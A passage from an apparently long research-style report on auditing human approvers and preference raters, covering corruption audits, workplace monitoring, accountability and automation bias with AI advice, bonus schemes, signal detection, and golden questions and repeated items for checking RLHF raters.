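In Buenos Aires, the effect of auditing partly wore off within months. A new city administration began a crackdown on corruption in 1996. The city's 33 public hospitals bought their supplies separately, according to *Transparencia y rendición de cuentas en los hospitales públicos de América Latina* (2000). *The Role of Wages and Auditing during a Crackdown on Corruption* (Di Tella and Schargrodsky, 2003) tracked the prices they paid for basic supplies of uniform quality, for which a higher price could not reflect a better product. Prices fell by 15 percent in the first nine months, then rose again but stayed 10 percent below their level before the crackdown. This was not a randomised trial, so other changes in the market or the hospitals may have contributed.

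Di Tella and Schargrodsky also looked at pay, since a well-paid buyer has more to lose from dismissal. During the first phase, when buyers could expect the most auditing, wages made no difference to prices. Later, when auditing was less intense, hospitals with better-paid buyers paid lower prices. One explanation is that nearly all buyers behaved honestly when auditing was most intense, however much they stood to lose, and that the size of the loss began to matter once they had a chance of getting away with cheating. U4's *Pay for honesty*, a briefing from an anti-corruption research centre, concludes that raising wages is likely to be ineffective where nobody faces punishment, and recommends combining better pay with basic audits and prosecution.

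Lagunes (2017) argues that accountability works only if wrongdoers risk punishment. The call-centre results suggest that this is too strong, because most callers behaved well even though they faced little punishment. It may be closer to the truth for people who already cheat. An organisation that knows many of its approvals are dishonest should therefore expect little from an audit that leads only to a report.

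### Whether control makes people try less

Economists and psychologists have long warned that close control can make people work less hard. The best-known laboratory evidence comes from *The Hidden Costs of Control* (Falk and Kosfeld, 2006). One participant acted as the employer and another as the worker, who chose how much to do for the employer. The employer could impose a minimum beforehand. Most workers did less when the employer imposed a minimum, and most of those who reacted badly said they took the minimum as a sign of distrust.

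Ploner, Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer (2010), in *Hidden Costs of Control*, later ran three repetitions of the versions with low and medium minimums, using 364 participants. Their results largely conflicted with the original study, and the hidden costs were mostly small. A minimum also differs from an audit. It restricts even people who would have done more anyway, much like a prompt that makes everybody wait thirty seconds before answering. An audit leaves approvers free to decide, though it may still signal distrust.

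Evidence from workplaces is broader but harder to interpret. *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) combined 70 independent samples and found no relationship between electronic monitoring and performance (a correlation of −0.01). Monitored employees were slightly more stressed (0.11), less satisfied (−0.10), and more inclined to break workplace norms (0.09), for example by wasting the employer's resources. Performance targets and feedback seemed to worsen the effects on stress and satisfaction.

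Monitoring may still work in some settings, despite the average of zero. The samples cover very different kinds of monitoring, and some, such as recording how long somebody spends on the phone, may have little bearing on how well they do the job. Employers may also monitor staff more closely where performance is already poor, which would hide a benefit in studies that only compare monitored workers with others. In field studies in call centres, *The Invisible Eye* found that calls were of better quality when less time passed between an employee's assessments. But that is a correlation too, and managers may have had other reasons for assessing some employees more often.

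How people are monitored probably matters. Ravid, White and colleagues found in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* that monitoring without a stated purpose did not improve performance, and that employees viewed monitoring more positively when it was transparent and less invasive. An audit of approvals can fairly easily be both. The employer can say which decisions the auditor may sample and what will happen after a finding, and leave the rest of the approver's working day unrecorded.

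These findings are compatible with the field experiments if the effect of monitoring depends on what people would otherwise have done. The callers, village officials and hospital buyers knew how to act properly, but some profited from acting improperly. An audit that threatened those profits changed their behaviour. When people already do more than anyone could demand, monitoring prevents little cheating and may reduce their goodwill. If they lack skill or information, it adds pressure without helping them judge. An employer could find out which situation it is in by planting both obvious and subtle bad cases before it announces an audit.

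### Hand-washing during and after monitoring

The longest record of how monitoring affects a routine check comes from hospitals. Staff are supposed to clean their hands whenever they enter a patient's room, which can mean a hundred times in a shift. Skipping one cleaning, like approving something without checking it, saves a little time and usually does no visible harm. *Motivating Process Compliance Through Individual Electronic Monitoring* (Staats, Dai and colleagues, 2017) studied 71 hospital units where staff wore radio badges that recorded whether they used the sanitiser dispensers. Managers could see each person's figures.

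UCLA Anderson Review's *Hospital Hand-Washing* reports that dispenser use rose from 28.4 to 46 times a day per bed when monitoring began, while staff without badges did not change their habits. Staats and colleagues note that a general trend or a public campaign is unlikely to explain the rise, because the units started at different times over three years. Use kept rising until the twentieth month and then declined. After three years, it was back to its level in the first month of monitoring, still far above the level before monitoring began.

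The badges helped more in hospitals where staff already washed their hands more often. This does not fit well with the view that monitoring mainly harms people who are already motivated. One possible reason is that colleagues and managers in a unit with strong norms respond to a bad figure. But handwashing did not increase in 16 of the 71 units. According to RFID Journal's *Researchers Say RFID-Related Process Improvements Require Managerial Commitment* (2016), the researchers worked from the badge supplier's data and did not visit the hospitals or study what managers did with the figures. Managers' use of the figures may explain why some units improved and others did not.

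Some units later took the badges away but kept counting dispenser use, which fell below its original level, though accounts differ on how far. UCLA Anderson Review gives 35 uses a day before monitoring and 28.4 after it ended, a fall of about a fifth, whereas RFID Journal reports compliance of about 46 percent before and 44 percent after. Depending on which figures are right, ending the monitoring left patients either clearly or only slightly worse off than if it had never begun.

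The researchers suspected that monitoring had replaced staff members' own reasons for washing their hands, which psychologists call crowding out, so that neither motive remained once the badges were removed. But in Becker's Hospital Review's *Monitoring hand hygiene may decrease compliance in the long run without follow-up*, Hengchen Dai says the team did not have the data to examine the psychology. Staff may also have taken the removal as a sign that managers no longer cared. And hospitals typically stopped using the badges when the budget ran out, after about a year, rather than at random. A hospital that lets such a budget run out may be neglecting hygiene in other ways.

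Improvements from other hygiene programmes also fade. In *Implementation of the world health organization hand hygiene improvement strategy*, compliance rose from 67 to 81 percent after the programme, then fell to 59 percent and recovered to 65. *Multifaceted interventions for healthcare-associated infections and rational use of antibiotics* reports that compliance fell from 62.9 percent in the two years after a programme to 51 percent several years later. Such declines can occur without crowding out, because habits weaken and trained staff leave.

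A company should therefore budget for auditing as a running cost, rather than announce a three-month audit and hope that it changes habits permanently. If the company has to save money, the call-centre experiment gives some reason to prefer a low, visible audit rate to no audits. Ending audits for a randomly chosen half of the approvers before ending them for everyone would show whether approvers become less careful, and whether they end up less careful than they were before audits began.

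### Penalties, bonuses and private feedback

After an audit, the employer can penalize the approver for missing bad items, pay a bonus for catching them, or only tell the approver in private what the auditor found. In the calculation, a bonus for each planted case caught gives the same incentive as a penalty of equal size for each one missed, but the employer pays the bonus and the approver pays the penalty. Suppose an approver checks all 100 requests that come in each day, two of them planted, and catches 80 percent of the planted ones. If the bonus or penalty is worth 125 minutes of wages per planted case, a bonus scheme would pay this approver 200 minutes' wages a day, which covers the time the checks take. A penalty scheme would take away 50 minutes' wages a day, even though the approver checked every item.

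Neither a reward nor a penalty that large would be acceptable. In most jobs, though, the employer already pays for the time an approver spends checking, so the approver gives up less than two minutes of their own time per item, and a smaller reward or penalty might be enough. Bonuses for catching bad items also give approvers more reason to refuse good ones and to work out which cases are planted.

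Bonuses for beating colleagues can also encourage misconduct. *The Effects of Wage Contracts on Workplace Misbehaviors* describes a field experiment with more than 80 workers and 6,500 calls to donors. Pay based on relative performance raised productivity compared with a fixed wage, but it also led to considerable cheating and sabotage of co-workers. Similarly, at the fundraising company studied by Nagin and colleagues, the bonus for pledges made false ones profitable. In their model, an employer who cannot rely on workers' consciences should pay smaller bonuses for output, and the same reasoning applies to approvers. Where developers earn a bonus for finishing tasks quickly, removing it may be simpler than adding a penalty to offset it.

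Private feedback often helps, although it affects the calculation only if the approver cares what the auditor thinks. A review by the Center for Evidence-Based Management (CEBMa) cites a meta-analysis of 131 controlled studies with 12,652 participants, in which feedback improved performance by 0.41 standard deviations on average. The effects varied widely, so a company cannot assume that its own feedback will work. Feedback is also better suited to correcting a lack of skill than to countering an incentive to approve.

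Making findings public within a team adds loss of reputation to the penalty, as the village meetings did in Java. It also humiliates people for honest mistakes and gives them a reason to dispute every verdict. Olken's experiment made the findings public in all the audited villages, so it doesn't show how much of the effect came from the publicity.

A single wrongful approval is weak evidence of carelessness, because even a careful approver in the earlier example will have about one finding a year. A company could respond to isolated findings with private feedback and keep penalties for repeated ones. If it penalized approvers only after three findings in a year, it would penalize 89 percent of those who never check and 9 percent of those who always do. These figures assume that findings occur independently and that all approvers receive equally difficult requests. But a year is a long time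 to leave a careless approver in charge of a live database, and planted cases can show a pattern within weeks.

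## Making approvers answer for decisions they take on an AI's advice

So far, this report has treated an audit mainly as a small chance of a penalty. An audit can also make approvers expect to be asked why they said yes. Psychologists call this accountability, the belief that you may have to justify a decision to someone else and that a poor justification will have consequences, even if only embarrassment. If that expectation makes people check more carefully, an employer could manage with smaller penalties. A systematic review by Aleksovska et al. (2019) found 266 experiments on accountability in 211 studies.

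### When expecting to explain a decision helps

Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, asked when accountability reduces errors of judgment, has no effect or makes them worse. They concluded that people think most carefully if they learn of the review before they form an opinion, don't know the reviewer's views, and expect the reviewer to be interested in how they decide rather than in a particular outcome. It also helps if the reviewer knows the subject, cares about accuracy and has a legitimate reason to ask.

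The timing of the warning matters because someone who expects questions can look for weak points in a decision before making it. Someone who hears about the review afterwards has already decided, and defending the decision is less embarrassing than admitting a mistake. If a company announces on Friday that it will review the week's approvals, approvers will give better excuses for Monday's approvals, but they won't have checked them any more carefully. An audit can draw its sample after the approvals, as long as approvers know from the start that any approval may be drawn. But participants in laboratory studies usually expect that they will definitely be interviewed, so an approver with a 5 percent chance of being questioned may react less.

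People who know a reviewer's views can take the shortcut of saying what the reviewer wants to hear. In *Do the Right Thing*, Brown (1999) put staff of several advertising agencies through a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability could lead them to stress what the people they answered to would find acceptable instead of the most accurate information, much as Facebook's moderators learned to predict the auditor's verdict. An approver who answers to a manager with a deadline knows that the manager wants a yes, while one who answers to a security team may conclude that the team wants a no.

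Judging people on how they decide may work less well in practice than in experiments. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, summarise experiments in which people who had to justify their methods searched for information more thoroughly than people who answered only for results. They also gave better-calibrated probabilities and were less inclined to keep investing in failing projects. In most of these experiments, however, participants did not know which methods the reviewer approved of, so they had to decide in a way that would satisfy almost anyone. Employers usually publish a procedure, and Patil and colleagues warn that people may then follow it to look reasonable, even where it is defective. They add that participants who answered for their methods usually expected to discuss their reasoning, while some of those who answered for results received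 only a bonus, so part of the benefit may have come from being treated with respect.

An experiment in *When humans stop thinking* (Le and Kunz, 2026) fits this warning. Participants played customer service staff who had to decide whether to use an AI-written letter about a broken television. The letter blamed the customer's power supply, although the diagnostic report pointed to a possible defect in the set. Some participants read that the company would judge them on whether they followed its review procedure, and others read that it would judge them on the result. In the first group, people who described themselves as more complacent were more inclined to trust the letter, but there was no such link in the second group. For a participant of average complacency, the two instructions made no significant difference, so the experiment is weak evidence that judging people on results prevents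 mistakes.

Approvers who expect an auditor to ask "Did you open the script?" will open it, whether or not they check what it does. A question such as "What convinced you that this command was safe?" has no standard answer and is closer to what participants faced in the experiments where accountability helped.

### Experiments with automated advice

Linda Skitka's research group studied the problem in simulated flights. In an experiment that Skitka reports in *Automation*, 80 students had to respond to 100 events on a screen. Half of the students had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses, but it failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions on another six. On average, students with the aid missed 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions.

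These students underestimated the aid, guessing that it announced 81 percent of events when it announced 94 percent. They also knew that it could fail and that their gauges were always right. The aid was useful overall, raising the average number of correct responses from 83.7 to 88.7. Knowing in general that a machine makes mistakes was evidently not enough to make people compare its advice with a gauge on the same screen.

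Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) tested accountability as a remedy. As Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) recount in *Check the box!*, people who were held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions checked the aid's recommendations more and made better decisions. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* provides similar evidence from 52 students who identified targets in simulated combat, with an aid that was right either 60 or 80 percent of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among those who were held accountable. With so few students, the study could easily have missed a real difference in the accountable group.

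Making professional pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance in simulated flights with automated aids. Pilots who said they felt accountable did double-check the automation more often and make fewer errors, and *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) reports a similar link. But conscientious people may both feel accountable and check more, in which case an employer can't produce the checking by announcing an audit. The experiment may also have had no effect because pilots already answer for their decisions every working day, so an experimenter's instruction adds little. Many employed approvers are probably more like the pilots than the students in this respect.

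The pilots also tended to "remember" signals that they would have expected but that never appeared. An approver who explains a decision a week later may make the same honest mistake. A short reason written at the moment of approval would be better evidence, but writing one for each of a hundred requests a day would soon become automatic. A company could limit the requirement to deletions, payments and other risky actions.

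In the most extensive recent work on AI output, Le and Kunz ran six experiments with 1,370 participants in all. Some participants read that they would have to justify their checks to a manager, and others that a basic check would do. In the first experiment, they judged four AI-written posts for a clothing shop, two of which contained errors, such as a claim that the shop was open around the clock. Participants who felt more accountable reported less complacency, and less complacent participants accepted fewer of the wrong posts. In a later experiment, the link between accountability and complacency was strongest among people who had a complicated task and other urgent work waiting, a situation many approvers would recognise. But these analyses compared participants by how accountable they said they felt, not by which instruction they had read. Conscientious people may simply have felt more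 accountable and been less complacent, and random assignment does not rule this out. The findings about pilots who felt accountable have the same weakness.

Kupfer and colleagues compared two messages an employer might show approvers. Participants chose between job applicants with the help of an AI dashboard. One group read general information, another read that the system could make errors, and a third read that they were responsible for the decision. The warning about errors led people to check more, but the reminder of responsibility did not. People who read the warning also thought their decisions were better. Their opinion alone proves little, but participants who checked more did tend to choose more suitable applicants.

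The reminder may have failed because responsibility differs from accountability. Kupfer and colleagues define responsibility as the duty to complete a task and accountability as the obligation to explain and justify a decision, so a person can accept responsibility without expecting to be questioned. Putting "You are responsible for what you approve" above every permission prompt would therefore probably achieve little. Examples of what agents have recently got wrong may work better, especially if they show approvers where to look. In another flight study that Kupfer and colleagues summarise, participants who had learned about automation bias and been encouraged to verify the aid did better than those who were only prompted to verify it. Two-person crews were as prone to the bias as people working alone, so a second approver is not a substitute for a reviewer.

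### When it is rational to accept an AI's answer

People may also accept an AI's advice because it isn't worth their while to do anything else. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, work out when this is so. Let p_AI be the chance that the AI is right and p_H the chance that a person would be right after working out the answer. R is what the person gains from a right decision, L is what they lose from a wrong one, and k is again the effort of checking. The two choices are then worth

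accepting: p_AI × R − (1 − p_AI) × L

working it out: p_H × R − (1 − p_H) × L − k

Accepting is at least as good when

p_AI ≥ p_H − k / (R + L)

Suppose a right decision is worth ten minutes of the person's time, a wrong one loses ten minutes, and working out the answer takes two. The last term is then 2/20, or 0.1, so someone who would be right 80 percent of the time should accept the advice of an AI that is right only 70 percent of the time. This person knows exactly how good the AI is and accepts worse decisions because the improvement is not worth the effort. If right and wrong decisions have consequences only when an auditor notices them, which might happen 2.5 percent of the time, R + L shrinks to half a minute. The last term becomes 4, and the person should accept everything, even from an AI that is always wrong.

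Holstein and colleagues propose a bonus, B, for people who work out an answer themselves and get it right. The condition becomes

p_AI ≥ p_H + (B × p_H − k) / (R + L)

The bias disappears when the bonus B equals k / p_H, which is 2.5 minutes in the example. A larger bonus creates the opposite bias. At five minutes, the same person should work out the answer themselves unless the AI is right at least 90 percent of the time. An employer would have to know the effort and the person's accuracy to set the bonus correctly, and both vary from case to case.

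### Fixed and targeted bonuses

To test the proposal, Holstein and colleagues recruited 180 people online and gave them five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted photographs. For each photograph, participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence, then either accepted the answer or chose one of 16 categories themselves. The researchers picked ten photographs that people tend to classify better than the AI does, ten that the AI classifies better, and ten that both classify about equally well.

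The three groups of 60 differed only in how they earned money. One received 6 pence for every correct answer. The fixed-bonus group received 3 pence for a correct answer and another 3 if they had chosen the category themselves. The targeted-bonus group received 3 pence for a correct answer and another 6 for choosing it themselves, but only on the half of the photographs where the AI's confidence was below 50 percent. The maximum earnings were £1.80 in every group.

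| | No bonus | Fixed bonus | Targeted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer where people do better | 22.1% | 15.4% | 13.1% |
| Accepted it where both do equally well | 48.5% | 17.7% | 32.4% |
| Accepted it where the AI does better | 73.4% | 29.7% | 52.3% |
| Overall accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Photographs finished in five minutes | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |
| Chose for themselves but gave the AI's answer | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |

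Both bonuses made people accept the AI's answer less often. Holstein and colleagues report overall acceptance of 50.5 percent without a bonus, 13.0 percent with the fixed bonus and 19.9 percent with the targeted one. The figures depend on how they weighted participants (an unweighted average of the first three rows of the table gives 48, 21 and 33 percent), but the drop is large either way.

The effect on accuracy is much less certain. Holstein and colleagues conclude that the targeted bonus improved decisions and the fixed one harmed them. But the differences from the group without a bonus are only about 0.1 standard deviations, which would normally be well within chance for groups of 60. They come out as highly significant because of the weighting. The most promising result is for photographs on which people do better than the AI, where accuracy rose from 49.9 to 57.3 percent with the targeted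 bonus, but even that result needs a larger trial.

The targeted bonus also slowed people down, and they reported a greater mental load. Multiplying accuracy by the number of photographs finished gives roughly 15.4 correct answers in five minutes with the targeted bonus, compared with 16.3 with no bonus and 17.0 with the fixed bonus. Slower, more accurate decisions may be worthwhile when someone is approving dangerous commands, but perhaps not in routine work.

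Many people in the fixed-bonus group seem to have collected the bonus without doing the work. They could remember the AI's answer, choose to decide for themselves, and then enter the same answer. Some admitted doing this for the money even when they agreed with the AI. The 45.4 percent in the last row overstates this gaming because it also counts people who honestly worked out an answer and agreed with the AI. But working out an answer should take longer than accepting one, and this group finished slightly more photographs than the group without a bonus.

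The targeted bonus left less room for copying the AI, because it paid nothing extra where the AI was confident. It requires the AI's stated confidence to match how often it is right, which an employer would have to check first. A bonus for stopping planted bad cases avoids the problem in another way, because the AI's answer is wrong in all of those cases.

### Defensive rejection

An approver who is held accountable only for wrongful approvals can avoid blame by rejecting more requests. This defensive rejection looks like improvement in an audit that samples only approvals.

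Signal detection, the branch of psychology behind the table of 1,000 items in the first section, separates the two. Each request arouses some level of suspicion, and the approver refuses it if that level is above a threshold. Bad requests tend to arouse more suspicion than good ones, but some good requests look more suspicious than some bad ones. An approver with a stricter threshold refuses at a lower level of suspicion, and so stops more bad requests but also more good ones. An approver who reads the script before deciding has better discrimination, meaning they can more reliably tell bad requests from good ones.

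The approver in that table stopped 8 of 20 bad items and wrongly rejected 10 of 980 good ones. Suppose the approver stops 12 of the 20 after an audit begins. The table below shows two ways this could happen.

| | Before the audit | Stricter threshold | Better discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad items stopped (of 20) | 8 | 12 | 12 |
| Good items rejected (of 980) | 10 | 34 | 10 |
| Share of approvals that are wrongful | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
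| Share of rejections that are wrongful | 56% | 74% | 45% |
| Discrimination (d′) | 2.07 | 2.07 | 2.57 |

The last row is the standard measure of discrimination:

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(share of good items rejected)

Here z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A d′ of zero means that the approver rejects good and bad items equally often. Before the audit, the approver catches 40 percent of bad items and rejects 1.02 percent of good ones, so d′ is −0.25 − (−2.32), or 2.07. The 34 in the second column is the result of keeping d′ at 2.07 while the catch rate rises to 60 percent, assuming that suspicion is normally distributed with the same spread for good and bad items.

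An auditor who re-examines only approvals can't tell whether an approver has adopted a stricter threshold or become better at telling good items from bad, because the wrongful share of approvals falls from 1.2 to 0.8 percent in both cases. Rejections rise from 18 to 46 with a stricter threshold, and a larger share of them are wrongful, whereas with better discrimination they rise only to 22 and a smaller share are wrongful. An auditor shouldn't conclude from one batch that discrimination has improved, though, because an approver whose catch rate is still 40 percent has about a 6 percent chance of stopping 12 or more of 20 bad items by luck. Pooled results or planted cases would give firmer evidence.

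The bonus experiment looks worse by the same measure. A participant with good discrimination would accept the AI's answer often where the AI does better and seldom where people do. From the acceptance rates in the earlier table, d′ is 1.39 without a bonus, 0.49 with the fixed bonus and 1.18 with the targeted one. The bonuses made people readier to choose for themselves, but no better at judging when to do so. Choosing for themselves did less harm than real refusals would, because participants could still enter the AI's answer, while an approver who refuses a good command has no second chance to get it right. On the photographs where the AI does better, accuracy even rose, from 81.4 percent without a bonus to 84.1 with the fixed bonus and 87.1 with the targeted one.

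In the example, the stricter threshold prevents four wrongful approvals and adds 24 wrongful rejections, so it is worthwhile if a wrongful approval does more than six times as much damage as a wrongful rejection. For commands that could delete a database, it surely does. But the company should choose the threshold, and an approver who answers only for wrongful approvals has no reason to stop at the company's choice. If the company wants approvers to weigh the two mistakes six to one, its penalties have to reflect how often it audits each kind of decision. Assuming it recognises mistakes equally well in both, the penalty for a wrongful approval has to be six times the penalty for a wrongful rejection if the audit rates are equal, and 120 times if it re-examines 5 percent of approvals and every rejection.

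## Auditing the people who rate AI outputs for training

Companies train chatbots partly on the judgments of paid preference raters. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a rater sees a prompt with two answers from a model and picks the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns from many of these choices to score answers. Most developers use the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the chance that people prefer the first answer is e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the two scores. Developers then train the chatbot to write answers that score highly, so careless ratings can affect its behavior with every user.

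Like a careless approver, a rater who picks an answer without reading either one saves effort and leaves the same log entry as one who chose carefully. The damage is even harder to trace than with a careless approval. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, point out that companies pool each rater's work with that of many others and often with AI-generated data, so nobody can tell from a disappointing chatbot which raters were careless. They cite research that found noise in more than 20 percent of the preferences in many datasets.

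### Honest raters disagree

An auditor can usually establish whether a command would have deleted a live database, but a preference often has no right answer to check. Liu, Wang and colleagues give the example of two answers to a question about the history of the bed, both sensible paragraphs that run from simple ancient platforms to modern mattresses. If an expert prefers the first and a rater prefers the second, their disagreement is little evidence that the rater didn't read them.

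Raters can also apply different standards. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) notes that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. Some projects ask for such differences. Meta told the raters for one large dataset to rely solely on their own opinion, according to *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025). An auditor who marked those raters down for disagreeing with an expert would be penalising them for following instructions.

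Whether a mismatch is an error therefore depends on what the ratings are for. A company that wants raters to apply its safety policy can treat departures from the policy as mistakes, but a company that wants to learn what the public likes can't. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) lists choices that every RLHF project has to make, such as whether to compare ratings with the designers' answers and whether to drop raters who give too many unexpected ratings. Existing projects make these choices very differently.

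### Expert checks and repeated items

Liu, Wang and colleagues model a rater who attends to a share η of the items and flips a coin on the rest. On the items that get attention, the rater picks the first answer with probability p, the share of all people who would prefer it. The company wants to know η but sees only the rater's choices.

One method is to have an expert judge a sample of the same items. If the expert picks the first answer with probability pₑ, the rater and the expert agree with probability

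(1 + cη) / 2, where c is the average of 4(p − ½)(pₑ − ½)

If nearly everyone prefers the same answer, c is close to 1. If opinion is evenly split, c is 0, and even a fully attentive rater agrees with the expert only half the time, as a guesser would.

The other method, self-consistency checking, shows the rater some items a second time and counts how often the two answers match. Attentive raters sometimes change their minds, which the model represents with a chance of δ/2. The answers then match with probability

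(1 + (1 − δ)η) / 2

This formula doesn't use other people's opinions. The table below applies both formulas to invented cases to show how many checks a company would need to tell a fully attentive rater from one who attends to 80 percent of items, if it accepts a 5 percent chance of misjudging either. The expert has the same preferences as the general population.

| Check | Matches, fully attentive rater | Matches, 80% attentive rater | Checks needed |
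|---|---|---|---|
| Expert, close items (75% of people prefer the same answer) | 62.5% | 60.0% | About 4,100 |
| Expert, clear items (95% prefer the same answer) | 90.5% | 82.4% | About 190 |
| Repeated items, attentive raters change 1% of answers | 99.0% | 89.2% | About 60 |
| Repeated items, attentive raters change 10% of answers | 90.0% | 82.0% | About 200 |

Liu, Wang and colleagues calculated the best that expert checking could do. They assumed an auditor who knows what share of people prefer each answer and uses that knowledge as well as possible. Even then, the chance of passing a careless rater plus the chance of failing a careful one is at least ½e^(−nD), where n is the number of items checked and D measures how differently the two raters answer. For the close items in the table, D is about 0.0064, so the auditor needs at least 250 checks to get that total down to 10 percent. A real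 expert needs far more checks because they know only their own preference.

The researchers found that even this ideal auditor would need 100 to 500 checks per rater to reach a reasonable error rate on three of the four datasets. Far fewer were enough on the fourth, where most preferences are clear. A rater might produce 1,000 ratings a week, so assessing each rater weekly would mean re-examining several hundred of them. The researchers remark that a company with the budget for this could hire the experts to do the rating instead.

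In their simulations, repeated items led to fewer errors than the ideal auditor over a wide range of sample sizes, especially on the dataset with the closest choices. Repeating 60 items would add only 6 percent to that rater's week and would require no expert. However, the comparison relies on preference shares that the researchers estimated from reward models and quality scores, some given by GPT-4, rather than by asking many people about each item.

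### What repeated items miss

A company cannot distinguish inattention from honest changes of mind by the match rate alone. If 90 percent of a rater's repeated answers match, the rater may attend to 80 percent of items and never change their mind (η = 0.8, δ = 0), or may attend to every item and change one answer in ten (η = 1, δ = 0.2). To tell these apart, the company has to know how often attentive people change their minds. They probably do so more often on close items, where the method is supposed to have its greatest advantage.

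Ghafouri and colleagues found considerable inconsistency in existing data. In one dataset, 100 raters scored the harmfulness of various prompts from 0 to 100, and three pairs of prompts asked for the same thing in different words. In 29 percent of 281 comparisons, a rater's two scores differed by more than 15 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a reworded version. Such inconsistencies also occurred among raters who passed attention checks. Raters are probably more consistent when choosing between two answers than when scoring out of 100, so δ may be smaller in ordinary preference rating, but a company would be unwise to assume it is close to zero.

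The model also assumes that inattentive raters answer at random. A rater who always picks the first answer is perfectly consistent without reading anything. Swapping the order of the answers the second time would expose this habit, but not the habit of always picking the longer answer. Raters who misunderstand the instructions the same way each time will also pass.

Removing inconsistent raters can change what the model learns. When Ghafouri and colleagues left out the least consistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6 percent of prompts. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average. This difference may be partly arithmetical, because a person who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room for inconsistency. In that case the filter would remove some lenient but honest raters. The researchers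 leave open whether such filtering produces a better reward model. It seems safer to treat low consistency as a reason to review a rater's work than as proof of carelessness.

### Golden questions

Golden questions, the rater's version of planted bad cases, avoid the problem of honest disagreement by using only items on which almost everyone agrees. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) derives two requirements for them. The answer must be nearly certain, because otherwise a mismatch could be a matter of taste, and the item must look like the others. In the formula for expert checks, a near-certain answer makes c close to 1, so a golden question is about as informative as a repeated item that attentive raters always answer the same way.

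To find golden questions, the researchers use a reward model to estimate, for each unrated pair of answers, the probability that people would prefer the first. They select the pairs with estimates furthest from one half and suggest that human experts check them. Among the 10 percent of pairs where the reward model was most certain, its choice matched the recorded preference more than 90 percent of the time on most of six preference datasets. The researchers recommend using a few dozen to a hundred golden questions, because raters can learn to recognise a small set.

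The number of golden questions also affects how accurate the audit is. A rater who attends to 80 percent of items and guesses on the rest will answer nine golden questions in ten correctly on average, since half of the guesses are right. This rater has an 81 percent chance of getting two out of two right, but only a 12 percent chance of getting 20 out of 20. A company that required a perfect score on 20 questions would also fail some careful raters who slipped once.

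Liu, Cai and colleagues tested golden questions on 90 people recruited through the research-participant website Prolific. Each person judged nine pairs of answers, choosing the safer answer in each. Two of the nine pairs were checks, and anyone who got both right received a bonus worth half the base payment. For 45 people, the checks were golden questions. The other 45 saw the same two pairs with an added instruction to select a particular answer, as in ordinary survey attention checks. The researchers compared the two groups' accuracy on the other seven pairs, which also had fairly clear answers.

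| | Passed both checks | Failed at least one | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golden questions | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Ordinary attention checks | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The researchers conclude that golden questions are better at identifying careful raters. There is good reason to expect this, because the added instruction could tell people to pick the less safe answer, and a rater who compared the answers carefully but overlooked the instruction would fail. But the two gaps differ by only about four points, or less than a third of one question per person. With so few people and questions, the standard error of that difference is about five points, so it could easily be due to chance.

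Golden questions also test only whether a rater handles easy items properly. A rater who skims both answers, picks the obvious winner when there is one and guesses otherwise will pass nearly all of them, yet contribute little on the close items. A company could use golden questions to catch raters who don't read at all, and repeated close items to look for those who only skim.

### Pass marks and proportional bonuses

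A company can pay a rater a fixed bonus for reaching a pass mark, or a bonus that rises with every check passed. If A is the share of n checks that the rater passes, the two schemes are

pass mark: base pay, plus a bonus if A ≥ the mark

proportional: α + β × A

Liu, Wang and colleagues compare both with an ideal in which the company can see η directly and pays for exactly the attention it wants. Real schemes do worse because pay depends partly on luck, and people who dislike risk want to be compensated for it. More checks reduce the role of luck. The company's loss compared with the ideal shrinks in proportion to

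1 / √(n log n) with a pass mark, and 1 / n with a proportional bonus

Increasing the number of checks from 100 to 1,000 cuts the loss to a tenth with a proportional bonus, but only to about a quarter with a pass mark.

The difference comes from how raters respond. With many checks, a rater whose attention is well above the pass mark is almost certain of the bonus, and further effort earns nothing, so the rater can ease off until failure becomes a real risk. As the number of checks, n, grows, the score becomes more precise and the rater can settle closer to the mark (at a distance proportional to √(log n / n)). Settling closer cancels part of the benefit of the extra checks, so the chance of an unlucky failure falls only as fast as 1 / √(n log n). With a proportional bonus, a little more attention always earns a little more money, so there is no mark to settle near, and luck averages out over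 the n checks. Liu, Wang and colleagues prove that no payment scheme can approach the ideal faster than 1 / n.

Better checks also reduce the loss. With a proportional bonus, the loss is inversely proportional to the information in each check, which is c² / (1 − c²η²). For repeated items, 1 − δ replaces c. If the company wants raters to attend to 95 percent of items, one repeated item from the third row of the first table gives about as much information as 110 expert checks on close items.

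These results describe what happens as n grows, and do not show which scheme is better with 20 golden questions. They also depend on raters' attitude to risk, since a proportional bonus reaches the ideal with a single check if the rater doesn't mind risk. Liu, Cai and colleagues also argue that pass marks keep raters close to a chosen standard, while a proportional bonus gives the company less control over how much attention raters give. Both papers assume that raters know the scheme and adjust their attention to it precisely. The fundraising callers described earlier mostly didn't exploit gaps in checking, so real raters may not settle just above a pass mark either.

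### Audits that researchers have documented

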